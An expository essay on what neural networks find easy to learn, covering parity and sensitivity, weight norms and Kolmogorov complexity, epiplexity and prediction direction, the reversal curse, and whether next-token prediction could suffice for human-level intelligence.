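The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. For a majority vote of five bits, the sensitivity at 11111 is zero, because flipping any one bit leaves four 1s. At 11100 it is three, because flipping any of the 1s changes the result. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the sensitivity of parity on N bits is N at every input. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) describes parity as, in a sense, the most sensitive Boolean function.

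*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with uniformly random parameters almost surely fails to compute parity once the input is long enough. At long input lengths, almost every transformer has at least one input where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged, but flipping a bit always changes parity. The theorem does not cover majority, which has exponentially many inputs where no single flip changes the output, and in the paper's experiments transformers learned majority reliably at moderate lengths.

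However, the theorem also covers the trivial task of reporting the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the answer. Transformers reliably learned this task at moderate lengths too. So we can't use a function's rarity among random parameters to predict whether training will find it.

A better explanation is that partial knowledge of a parity function doesn't improve predictions. Suppose the answer is the parity of ten particular bits among 50 random ones. A network that has identified nine of the ten still predicts at chance, because the tenth is equally likely to preserve the answer or reverse it. Gradient descent follows average improvements over the data, and here there is almost none until the network has nearly the whole solution. *Sometimes less is more* traces the formal argument to Michael Kearns's 1998 work on learners that use only statistical averages of the data. In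 the worst case, such a learner needs exponentially many of these averages to learn a parity function.

Intermediate steps remove this obstacle. If a model writes down the running parity after each bit, every new result depends only on the previous result and the next bit, so the model only has to learn a function of two bits and apply it repeatedly. This helps explain why worked sequences made such a difference in the parity experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues.

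Noise in the input makes sensitive functions even harder to learn. If each recorded bit has a 10% chance of being wrong, a rule that copies one bit is right 90% of the time, but the parity of five recorded bits matches the true parity only about 66% of the time. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) compares transformers with LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, on this kind of noisy data. The LSTMs generally failed to learn the Boolean functions, while the transformers learned some and failed on others. *Trapped by simplicity* attributes the transformers' failures to their bias towards low sensitivity.

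### Transformers and recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one token at a time and keeps an internal state, while a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Parity needs only one bit of state, so it seems well suited to a recurrent network. Researchers compare the two designs on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. A language is regular if a machine with a finite number of states can recognise it.

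According to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), recurrent networks with fixed numerical precision can recognise all regular languages, but the idealised transformers that theorists study cannot. One important distinction is whether a language is *star-free*, which roughly means that it can be recognised without counting in cycles. For example, the strings made of some number of a's followed by some number of b's form a star-free language, but the strings made only of an even number of a's do not, and recognising them is a version of parity.

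Experiments have found a similar difference. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2020 work by Bhattamishra and colleagues in which transformers did worse than LSTMs on languages with periodic patterns or modular counting, and even on some simple star-free languages. It also cites a 2022 result that both designs can handle nested structures, such as brackets within brackets, if the nesting has a fixed maximum depth.

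But *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* also proves that for some languages, a transformer can be exponentially smaller than any recurrent network that recognises the same strings. Which patterns count as simple therefore depends on the architecture. Kolmogorov complexity depends much less on the choice of programming language, because programming languages can interpret one another. A network with a fixed number of layers generally cannot interpret other networks in this way.

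### Small weights and short programs

Developers commonly use *weight decay*, which shrinks a network's parameters, or weights, slightly at every update. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a connection between small weights and short programs. Let K be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function. Among all networks of a certain kind that compute the function, take the one whose weights have the smallest total size, where size means the sum of their absolute values or of a power of them, such as their squares. If the smallest nonzero weight allowed counts as 1, this minimum approaches, as K grows:

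K / log₂ K

The title is therefore a simplification. If the shortest program for a function is a million bits long, the formula gives a minimum of about 50,000, but the result is exact only in the limit.

The proof first converts a network into a program, then a program into a network. A network with m nonzero weights can be described by listing the positions and values of those weights. Each position takes about log₂ m bits, so the resulting program has about m log₂ m bits. Conversely, the positions of m nonzero weights in a large matrix of mostly zeros can store about m log₂ m bits of program, and a fixed-size part of the network can run that program.

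The theorem assumes a looped network, which applies the same layers repeatedly and has memory that grows as it runs, so that it can carry out any computation. It also assumes that each weight has fixed numerical precision. An ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers is not looped in this way, although writing a chain of thought can give it a similar loop. Most importantly, the result concerns the smallest possible weights, and Musat does not show that training finds them.

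The theorem also does not explain why untrained networks favour simple sequences. Musat considers looped networks with independently drawn random weights. As the networks grow, either almost none have weights that are small in total, or almost all never produce output.

### Training for a short description

Shaw and colleagues tried another approach in their 2025 work on two-part codes, making description length part of the training objective. They prove that good codes exist by using a transformer as an interpreter. Learned vectors placed in front of the input hold a program, and the remaining weights run it, so the network's description length is the length of the program plus a constant.

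For training, they used a smoother objective that adds to the usual log loss an estimate of the number of bits needed to describe the weights. Weights take fewer bits to describe if they cluster tightly around a few shared values or need little precision. The researchers tested the objective on parity, starting either from random weights or from a solution they had built by hand with the ALTA compiler.

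| Starting weights | Objective | Cost of the weights (bits) | Loss on training labels (bits) | Accuracy on new lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Log loss only | not counted | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks classified every training example correctly, but the weights trained under the description-length objective took over 3,000 times as many bits to describe as the hand-built ones. Shaw and colleagues found a possible cause in a simpler experiment, where the shared values had collapsed into a single cluster instead of the several narrow clusters in the good solution. A better objective is therefore not enough if the optimiser cannot find its minimum, and the same problem could limit weight decay.

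### What "simple" means for a network

Sterkenburg points out that every predictor has a simplicity bias relative to some description language, because any set of probabilities corresponds to a set of code lengths. Saying that networks prefer simplicity is therefore informative only if we also say how to measure simplicity. He criticises attempts to link the bias of networks to Solomonoff induction, including a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues in which the functions that random networks computed most often had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. He considers this an interesting discovery about one particular bias, and thinks the useful question is which data suit that bias.

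He seems right about this. The experiments show that neural networks prefer repetition, outputs that change slowly as the input changes, functions that don't depend on every input bit, and computations that need few layers. These preferences sometimes coincide with a preference for short programs. If a Lempel–Ziv compressor greatly shortens a long sequence, a short program must exist for that sequence, because the decompressor and the compressed file together form such a program.

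The reverse does not hold. A one-line program can compute parity, but parity has the highest possible sensitivity, and computing it sequentially takes more layers as the input grows. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge a more general limit, which is that a standard transformer does a bounded amount of computation on each input and so cannot run many short programs that take a long time to finish.

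Most of this evidence comes from small networks, untrained models or single artificial tasks, and GPT-3 is several generations old, so it is hard to say how strong these preferences are in current language models. But the parity results suggest that how hard a pattern is to learn depends on how it is presented in the training data. A network that almost never finds a rule from questions and answers alone may learn it easily from text that shows the intermediate steps.

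## Limited computation and the direction in which a sequence is predicted

The direction in which a model predicts a sequence can also affect how hard a pattern is to learn. Direction makes no difference in classical information theory, because the theory doesn't account for how much computation a prediction takes.

### Two primes and their product

Suppose each line of a dataset contains two random primes, the smaller one first, followed by their product, such as 101, 113, 11413. The primes are unpredictable, but a model that has seen them can compute the product, so the product adds nothing to the log loss.

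When the product comes first, a learner with unlimited computation can factor 11413 by trying every divisor, so it predicts 101 and 113 with certainty. All of the loss then falls on the product. The total loss is the same as when the primes come first, because each pair of primes has exactly one product and each product comes from exactly one pair.

The same holds for any x and y. If H is the entropy, then:

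H(x) + H(y | x) = H(x, y) = H(y) + H(x | y)

Kolmogorov complexity has the same symmetry, apart from a small correction. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) applies the argument to text to show that the lowest loss per token any model could reach is the same for a text and its reversal.

Any laptop can factor a small number such as 11413, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product of two primes hundreds of digits long in a practical amount of time. Multiplying those primes takes a fraction of a second. A learner with limited computation that sees the product first therefore needs bits to encode the product and then more bits to encode the primes, even though the product already determines them.

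### One-way functions

A function is one-way if it is fast to compute but no fast algorithm can recover an input from an output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes seems to be one-way. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern cryptography depends on them.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove that if one-way permutations exist, order matters to a learner with limited time. A permutation here is a function f that pairs every string of n bits with a different string of n bits. Choose x at random and let y = f(x). Let H_poly be the average log loss of the best predictor that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Then for any constant c, once n is large enough:

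H_poly(y) + H_poly(x | y) > H_poly(x) + H_poly(y | x) + c × log₂ n

The proof bounds each of the four terms. Both x and y are uniformly random strings, so the loss on either one alone is n bits, up to a constant. A predictor given x can compute y, so its loss on y is almost zero. Anyone with a good predictor of x given y could invert f by sampling a guess from it, and the guess's chance of being correct would equal the average probability the predictor assigns to the true x. Because f is one-way, that average must fall below 1/nᶜ for large enough n. The average loss is at least the negative logarithm of the average probability, so the average loss on x given y is at least c × log₂ n bits.

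The guaranteed gap is small, since log₂ n is only about 20 even for a million bits, but it is a lower bound and the true gap may be much larger. Finzi and colleagues also show that a fast model that can predict in either order, and predicts the easy direction almost perfectly, must violate Bayes' theorem. For some strings, the joint probability it computes going forwards differs from the one it computes going backwards.

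### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Log loss measures how unpredictable the data look to a learner, but not how much the learner had to work out to reach that loss. Finzi and colleagues measure the two separately by adding a time limit to the two-part code described earlier.

Fix a time limit T. Consider all programs that can, within T steps, compute the probability of any given dataset and also draw a random sample. Let P* be the one that minimises

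|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, X is the whole dataset, and E is the average over the datasets that the source could produce. The two parts of the minimum then get separate names:

- *Epiplexity*: S_T(X) = |P*|, the length of the best program.
- *Time-bounded entropy*: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the loss that remains when that program predicts the data.

Suppose we have only three programs for some dataset. The first treats the data as coin tosses; it is 50 bits long and leaves a loss of 10,000 bits. The second uses shortcuts; it is 2,000 bits long and leaves a loss of 5,000 bits. The third is 300 bits long and leaves no loss because it exactly simulates the process that produced the data, but it takes years to run. With no time limit, the simulation is the best program, so the epiplexity is 300 bits and the entropy is zero. With a limit of one day, the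 program with shortcuts is best, so the epiplexity is 2,000 bits and the entropy is 5,000 bits. The same data look both more random and more structured to a learner with less time.

Real coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program is a short one that gives every outcome equal probability. An endless repetition of 01 has little entropy or epiplexity. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can tell from coin tosses. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most the length of the seed. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for polynomial-time learners, the output has nearly the maximum possible entropy and almost constant epiplexity.

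It is harder to prove that any data have high epiplexity. Assuming one-way functions exist, the paper proves that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as log n. This is very little compared with what language models seem to learn from text, and the proof does not give an example. The argument that real data contain a lot of learnable structure therefore depends on measurements.

### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

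Nobody can search through all programs that run within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues search through neural networks instead. Their simpler estimate is the area under the training loss curve above its final value:

S ≈ sum over batches of (loss on the batch before training on it − loss on it under the final model)

If the losses on five equal batches are 8, 5, 4, 3 and 3 bits, and the final model's loss is 3 bits on each, the estimate is the sum of the differences, 5 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8 bits. The estimate is small for pure noise, where the loss never falls, and for very simple data, where it falls almost immediately. It is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

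The estimate comes from the prequential code, which encodes both the data and the trained network and whose length is the area under the loss curve. Subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the data with the final network should leave the number needed to encode the network itself. This calculation is repeated for networks of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, and the estimate uses the network that gives the shortest total description for a given amount of computation.

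They call this approach useful but not rigorous. Both lengths in the subtraction are only upper bounds on the true ones, so their difference need not be an upper bound on anything. The subtraction also relies on the symmetry of information, which does not hold under a time limit. So even if a program of the estimated length exists, it may take too long to run.

Their other method, *requential coding*, gives an explicit code for the network with a known running time. It uses two networks, a teacher trained on real data and a student trained on text that the teacher generates. The code only has to specify the teacher's samples to a receiver who already has the student, which takes few bits if the two networks make similar predictions. Adding up those bits over training gives the length of the student's description. Finzi and colleagues report that requential coding is usually two to ten times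 slower than the simpler method. *Requential Coding* (2026), the full account of the method, reports that it takes about 2.33 times the arithmetic of ordinary training, or 1.33 times if saved copies of the teacher already exist.

The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger than the requential one. The two correlate well across the datasets in the paper, particularly among similar datasets, so the loss-curve estimate may be good enough for ranking datasets even though its absolute values are unreliable. A rigorous code for one network doesn't determine the epiplexity of the data, because the best program might not be a transformer and could be longer or shorter than that code.

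### Three cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, numbered from 0 to 255. Three of them behave very differently:

- *Rule 15*: a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value.
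- *Rule 30*: a cell takes its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1.
- *Rule 54*: a cell keeps its own value, reversed if either neighbour is 1.

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from the starting row. Under rule 15, each step shifts the row by one cell and flips every value, so after 48 steps the flips cancel and only the shift remains. The loss quickly fell to its minimum, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30, the loss did not improve, so the data had maximal entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling as the researchers added computation, and epiplexity was high. This rule produces gliders, small shapes that move along the row and interact when they collide, which a model can use to make predictions.

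Rules 30 and 54 are almost the same length and take the same amount of computation to run, but Rule 30 produced apparent noise and Rule 54 produced structure that a network could learn. This helps explain how synthetic data can be useful. By Shannon's measure, a deterministic program cannot add information to its input. But its output can contain much that is new to a learner that lacks the compute to reverse or repeat the computation. The same reasoning applies to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, whose large trained networks came from a short set of rules and a simple training procedure.

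Finzi and colleagues also tested whether the direction of prediction matters, using eight steps of rule 30. Researchers believe the rule is hard to reverse but have not proved it. A transformer learned to predict the later row from the earlier one about as well as is theoretically possible. When it had to predict the earlier row from the later one, its loss stayed above the theoretical minimum.

### Chess games with the final board first

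Predicting a sequence in the harder direction may also teach a model more. Finzi and colleagues tested this with chess games from Lichess, putting either the moves before the final position of the pieces or the final position before the moves. A model only has to replay the game to predict the final position from the moves, but to predict the moves from the final position, it has to work out how a game could have ended there.

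They trained transformers with 1 million to 160 million parameters on about 5 billion characters in each order. With the board first, both the loss and the estimated epiplexity were higher. The difference disappeared when little computation was used, perhaps because the models then learned only surface patterns that are the same in both orders.

The researchers then took a 10-million-parameter model trained on each order and fine-tuned it on two new tasks, with 50,000 examples per task. The two models were about equally accurate at solving difficult chess puzzles. The other task was to judge which side was ahead in a position, and by how much, by choosing one of nine categories. The model trained with the board first was significantly more accurate at this task, even though its training loss before fine-tuning was worse.

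This is good evidence that training loss alone can be a misleading guide to choosing data, but weaker evidence that epiplexity explains the result. In the position-judging task, the model is given a board and must predict a category, so the board comes first, as it did in the board-first games. The other model had seen boards only at the end of games and had never used one to predict what came next. Practice at reading boards, rather than the total amount of structure learned, might explain the result. The comparison also covers only two orderings and one model size.

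### When a predictor needs more than the generator

A perfect predictor only has to match the probabilities of the process that produced its data, but it may have to be more complex than that process. The process can sample a hidden value and compute the data from it, while the predictor has to infer the hidden value from the data.

Finzi and colleagues demonstrated this with four steps of rule 30 on a row of 32 cells. They hid the first h cells of the starting row from the model, for h from 0 to 5, and had it predict the final row one cell at a time. Hiding cells barely changes the generating program, which only has to delete them, but it changes the predictor's task a lot. With five cells hidden, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible starting rows. The model can find the right one by running the rule on all of them and eliminating those whose results don't match the final-row cells revealed so far.

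The loss converged to h bits, which is what the elimination strategy would achieve. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, and the estimated epiplexity grew too. These results are consistent with the strategy but don't show directly that the networks used it.

Another experiment used a task that can be solved without trying every possibility. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Finzi and colleagues used eight symbols and drew a new table of probabilities for each sequence, with one row for each current symbol. They gave the model this table with some rows removed, followed by 512 symbols generated from the full table.

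If a row is present, the model can look up the probabilities. If it is missing, the model has to estimate them by counting what has followed that symbol so far. Looking up is enough when no rows are missing, and counting is enough when all eight are. When one to seven are missing, the best predictor needs to do both. In these cases, the models' final loss matched the theoretical value for using both methods, and epiplexity was higher than at either extreme. The predictor had to learn to count even though the program that generated the sequences doesn't count.

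So a model can learn a method that its data source never used. The program that computes the model's probabilities can be more complex than the one that generated the data, even though no probability distribution is better than the true one. Finzi and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that there is no general limit on how much longer the best predictor can be than the generator, even if the predictor has more time than the generator.

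Limited time can force a predictor to become more complicated even when nothing is hidden from it. In the paper's experiment with 64 steps of rule 54, some transformers predicted the final row directly. Others, which the paper calls looped models, first wrote out intermediate rows, much as a language model writes a chain of thought. With more computation, the direct models predicted better and their epiplexity rose. The researchers suggest that these models were learning more about how gliders move and collide.

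Above a certain amount of computation, a looped model with 16 stages of four steps each suddenly gave a much shorter total description, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. The model had probably learned the rule itself and was applying it repeatedly. Models with two, four or eight stages had no advantage over direct prediction, perhaps because each stage was still too long to justify writing out another row.

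The two solutions resemble the two ways to compute parity, where the sequential program has fewer rules but needs more layers. They also show that epiplexity can fall when a model learns a better explanation of its data. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be rare for natural data, where the short solution, such as simulating the physics of the world that produced a text, requires far too much computation.

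### Epiplexity and transfer to other tasks

The hope is that models trained on data with more epiplexity will do better on tasks outside the training data, which researchers call *transfer*, because a model can reuse what it has stored in its parameters but not noise.

Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small greyscale images, training models of up to 160 million parameters on up to 5 billion tokens of each. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, although the images had the most information in total. Over 99% of the information in the images, such as the exact brightness of each pixel, was unpredictable to the model. Finzi and colleagues offer text's higher epiplexity as an explanation for why training on text helps with so many other tasks.

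To estimate epiplexity at larger scales, they used published formulas for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. For a trillion tokens of text and unlimited computation, their formula gives about 90 billion bits of epiplexity (about 11 gigabytes), or about 3% of the total description length. These numbers are only a rough guide because they come from extrapolating the less rigorous estimate well beyond the experiments behind the formulas. The estimate also depends on how the data are represented. For images, it rose considerably when learned image tokens replaced raw pixels.

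Adaptive Data Optimization, a method for choosing training data, provides more evidence. During training, it favours the parts of the corpus on which the loss is falling fastest. In an earlier experiment with models of 1.3 billion parameters, it improved results on downstream tasks and on two other text collections. Finzi and colleagues found that it had also selected data with higher epiplexity, although that was not its stated aim. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) selects for epiplexity directly, by forecasting the loss curve in each domain and choosing the batches expected to add the most. It also reports a key limitation of the Pile, the corpus used in the earlier experiment, as a test of whether selecting data improves transfer, which somewhat weakens the earlier result.

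*PRECOCIAL* (2026), which trains models on synthetic sequences before text, tested the connection on 26 programs that generate such sequences. Programs whose data had more epiplexity tended to lead to better predictions of Wikipedia text, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and perplexity on that text. (Perplexity rises with log loss, so lower is better.) The final loss on the synthetic data had almost no correlation with that perplexity (−0.08). But epiplexity was less reliable for comparing similar programs. In two of three automated searches for better programs, an intermediate program's data had more epiplexity than the final program's, although the final program led to better predictions. The researchers measured epiplexity with a network of only 0.69 million parameters, so the ranking might be different with larger networks.

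*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) challenges the idea that a single score computed from pretraining can explain transfer. (OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) It argues that a dataset can score higher than another but give worse accuracy on a particular new task, because the score does not take the task into account.

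Finzi and colleagues make the same concession, that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whatever that structure is about. A model could learn a great deal from chess games without getting better at translating French. The counterexample shows that epiplexity can't guarantee transfer, but it could still be a rough guide when the later tasks are unknown or very broad. *PRECOCIAL* suggests that it works better for eliminating poor data sources than for choosing between good ones.

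Epiplexity is also difficult to use directly as a training objective. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither way of estimating it gives gradient descent a signal that takes little compute to calculate for each batch.

### Text in reverse

Ordinary language is also easier to predict in one direction. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) compared models that predict the next token with models that predict the previous one. Once the models were large enough, predicting forwards gave a slightly lower loss, and the difference was very consistent across languages, model sizes and lengths of training.

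The proof that both directions have the same minimum loss concerns a perfect predictor, so this difference does not contradict it. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the difference to computational complexity and sparsity. Perhaps writers tend to arrange text so that later words are fairly easy to work out from earlier ones, as a product is easy to compute from its factors.

In the chess experiment, the direction with the higher loss also gave better transfer, but *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) gives little support for expecting the same of language models. It trained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 774 million parameters on twenty years of neuroscience papers, either forwards or backwards. The backward models had consistently higher perplexity but performed about as well as the forward models on BrainBench, a test of predicting the results of neuroscience studies.

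### The reversal curse

Direction also affects which facts a model can recall. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes an experiment that tested this. Researchers had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions of celebrities, then paired them at random so that no model could already know the facts. In some training sentences the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In others, about different people, the description came first. After fine-tuning, the researchers gave the model the second half of a fact and checked whether it could produce the first. The model was no more likely to produce the correct answer than random words.

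Unlike factoring, reversing such a fact takes almost no computation, so one-way functions cannot be the explanation. The training signal is a more likely cause. A sentence that starts with the name trains the model to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description. A learner that stored the fact as a link between the two could use it in either direction, but next-token training does not require the model to store it that way.

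*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. It compared Llama, an ordinary next-token model, with GLM, whose pretraining includes filling in missing stretches of text. On one reversal task, GLM was right about 80% of the time and Llama was never right. BICO, a fine-tuning method that changes the training objective, raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. This improvement is more convincing evidence than the comparison with GLM, because the two models also differ in other ways.

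Another remedy is to change the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once in reverse, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. The sentence about Daphne Barrington would then also appear with the film title first and her name at the end. This gave far better results on reversal tasks than ordinary training with the same total computation. It also improved results on standard tasks when both methods used the same original data, though reverse training then took about twice the computation.

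Golovneva and colleagues argue that a larger corpus alone will not solve the problem. Famous facts appear many times and in both orders, but most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. Synthetic rewrites of the training texts could help if they state these rare facts in both orders. These studies of the reversal curse date from 2023 and 2024, so they do not establish how often the largest current models still fail this way.

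## The argument that next-token prediction could suffice

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, made the best-known case for next-token prediction in interviews in 2023. He had long believed that a network that compresses data very well must find the hidden structure in it. He did not set this out as a formal argument, but it needs four premises:

1. Text and other recorded data carry traces of the processes that produced them.
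2. Predicting the data well enough requires a model of those processes.
3. Gradient training can find such a model with feasible amounts of data and computation.
4. Prompting or sampling can then draw out the resulting ability.

### Premise 1: what recorded data leave out

In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the transcript of a conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sutskever claims that text is "a projection of the world". His example is that a network trained only on text can report that red is more like orange than like blue, even though it has never seen anything, because people write about colours in ways that reflect how they look. He grants that this kind of information gets into text slowly. A person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime and so needs eyes, but a network can train on trillions. He describes the relation between text and vision as an exchange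 rate, and doubts that there is a sharp line between what can and can't be learned from text.

One objection is that people don't write down most of their reasoning. A published proof omits the failed attempts, and a doctor's notes may omit whatever first made the doctor suspicious. Some of this reasoning survives in drafts, forum threads and software revision histories, and a model can partly infer the missing steps from the written ones. But this inference can take a lot of computation. When Finzi and colleagues hid cells of a cellular automaton from a predictor, the computation needed to make up for them grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

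Records also lack interaction, since they show what followed actions that other people chose. If people in a corpus carry umbrellas before it rains, a model can learn to predict rain from umbrellas without learning that handing out umbrellas would not cause rain. A defender of next-token prediction can point out that text is full of experiments, failed repairs and bug reports, where somebody changed one thing and wrote down the result. That seems right, but a model that acts will create situations that nobody has recorded.

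Yann LeCun, whose company AMI Labs is building an alternative to language models, argues that training on text alone can never reach human level because text contains too little information. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* covers a February 2026 speech in which he put public internet text at about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years. 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, gives the calculation. Some 20 to 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each come to 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in 2 megabytes per second through the optic nerve, or about 115 terabytes in total.

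The two totals are similar, but a byte of video and a byte of text are not equally useful. In the epiplexity measurements described earlier, images had more information than text but less learnable structure. People blind from birth also get none of this visual data and are no less intelligent, although they still have touch, hearing and movement. So the byte count is weak evidence. LeCun's point about movement and its consequences seems stronger. He argues that an agent has to predict what its actions will do, and that language models cannot. This is too strong, since a model trained on records of computer sessions is trained to predict what a command will print, but text covers physical actions much less thoroughly.

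LeCun objects to predicting raw data, not to prediction itself. In his preferred design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, a network compresses images or sounds into an abstract state, discarding unpredictable detail, and then predicts the next state. According to Transformer, a robot using one version of this design moved unfamiliar objects on command. He accepts that predicting raw data works for language, which comes in discrete units, but thinks it fails for continuous, noisy data such as video.

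His statements in 2026 also vary in strength. In an April lecture, according to Brown University (2026), he called the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that in June he allowed that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". The second statement is about speed and is compatible with thinking that prediction would suffice in principle.

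Premise 1 supports only the claim that next-token prediction could suffice in principle. Even then, the support is stronger for recorded data in general than for text alone. Sutskever concedes, in giving his exchange rate, that some things are easier to learn from sources other than text.

### Premise 2: the detective novel and the rare skill

Sutskever's example for the second premise is a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and says "the murderer's name is", and the model has to predict the next word. If there are eight suspects, a model that uses only their names gives each a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 3 bits. A model that also uses the clues might give the right name a probability of 0.95, for a loss of about 0.07 bits. So the better predictor must in some sense have understood the plot.

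However, there are easier ways to do better than 1/8. The murderer in such books is rarely the first person the police suspect, and the author often gives the culprit a suspiciously good alibi. If these habits of the genre raise the probability to 1/3, the loss falls from 3 bits to about 1.6, almost half of the possible reduction, without any detective work. The words "well enough" in premise 2 therefore matter, because a model can predict somewhat better than chance without modeling the crime.

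The loss also gives very little weight to the murderer's name. Suppose a skill saves 5 bits whenever it applies, which means raising the probability of the right token from 1/64 to 1/2, but it applies to only one token in a million. It lowers the mean loss by

5 / 1,000,000 = 0.000005 bits per token

A skill that helps only on rare tokens might lower the average loss by 0.000005 bits per token. A slightly better grasp of punctuation that saved 0.001 bits on every token would lower it 200 times as much. Two models could therefore have practically the same loss even if only one had the rare skill. But the rare tokens may be the ones people care about, such as the step on which a proof depends.

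Some evidence suggests that averaging prediction loss over all tokens hides what matters for performance on later tasks. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement by Fang and colleagues in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. A model's perplexity on those tokens correlated at about −0.96 with its performance on later tasks, while its perplexity on the other 91% showed almost no correlation.

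A defender has three replies. First, the saving is tiny per token but adds up over a large corpus. In the 15.1 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining, the skill would apply about 15 million times and save about 75 million bits, so a learner that minimised description length would acquire the skill if describing it took fewer bits than it saved. Ordinary training does not reliably minimise description length, however, as the parity experiments showed. Second, rare skills overlap. Keeping track of who knows what helps with detective novels, court reports, gossip and instructions for card games. Third, developers can change the data. If they select text so that the skill applies to one token in a thousand, the skill lowers the mean loss by 0.005 bits. This reply is the most practical, but it makes the skill depend on somebody knowing which text to select.

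The experimental evidence on whether predictors model the processes behind their data is mixed. In 2017 Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its internal units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had labelled the reviews. Sutskever regards this as early support for his view. But a reviewer's mood affects words throughout the review, so learning to detect it lowers the loss far more than learning the one-in-a-million skill would.

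Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected in 2023 that language models work on "fossilized" outputs of human language and have no generative model of the world. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* quotes this objection and replies that language models do build models of the world, such as an internal map of the Earth. Transformer describes one experiment supporting each view. In the first, a small GPT-style model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves. In the second, transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions in New York became nearly flawless at predicting the next turn, but the map implied by their internal representations contained nonsensical routes.

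The Othello result refutes the claim that a next-token predictor can never have a model of the process behind its data. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that calling a system "just a next-token predictor" confuses levels, because the phrase describes what the system was trained to do, not how it does it. But the New York result shows that near-perfect prediction on one kind of data doesn't guarantee a correct model. A defender would say that training on data with more detours and closed roads would have penalised the false map. This is plausible, but it makes the argument depend on broader data and lower loss. Premise 2 therefore supports sufficiency in principle, but in practice only for processes that affect many tokens or that the corpus covers from many angles.

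### Premise 3: Malach's theorem and its condition

Training may fail to find a good model of the data even if one exists. The most general positive result is in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023). It concerns linear predictors, which are far simpler than transformers and choose the next token by taking weighted sums of the earlier tokens.

Suppose a program computes a function f in T(n) steps on inputs of size n. For any probability distribution over those inputs, there is a dataset of token strings, each no longer than some polynomial in T(n), such that training a linear next-token predictor on it efficiently yields a close approximation to f.

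Intermediate tokens let a predictor that uses only linear rules compute more than it otherwise could. For example, no single linear rule can compute "exactly one of a and b is 1", where a and b are each 0 or 1. But suppose the training text includes a token c before the answer, which is 1 when both a and b are 1 and 0 otherwise. One linear rule computes c by checking whether a + b is at least 2, and another computes the answer by checking whether a + b − 2c is at least 1. Neither rule is hard to learn when c is in the text.

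The general proof does the same on a large scale:

1. Convert the program into a circuit of simple gates, each of which compares a weighted sum of earlier values with a threshold. The number of gates grows only polynomially with the program's running time.
2. Write each training example as the input followed by the output of every gate in turn.
3. Learn each gate separately. Since all the values it uses are already in the text, this is an ordinary linear classification problem, for which efficient methods exist.
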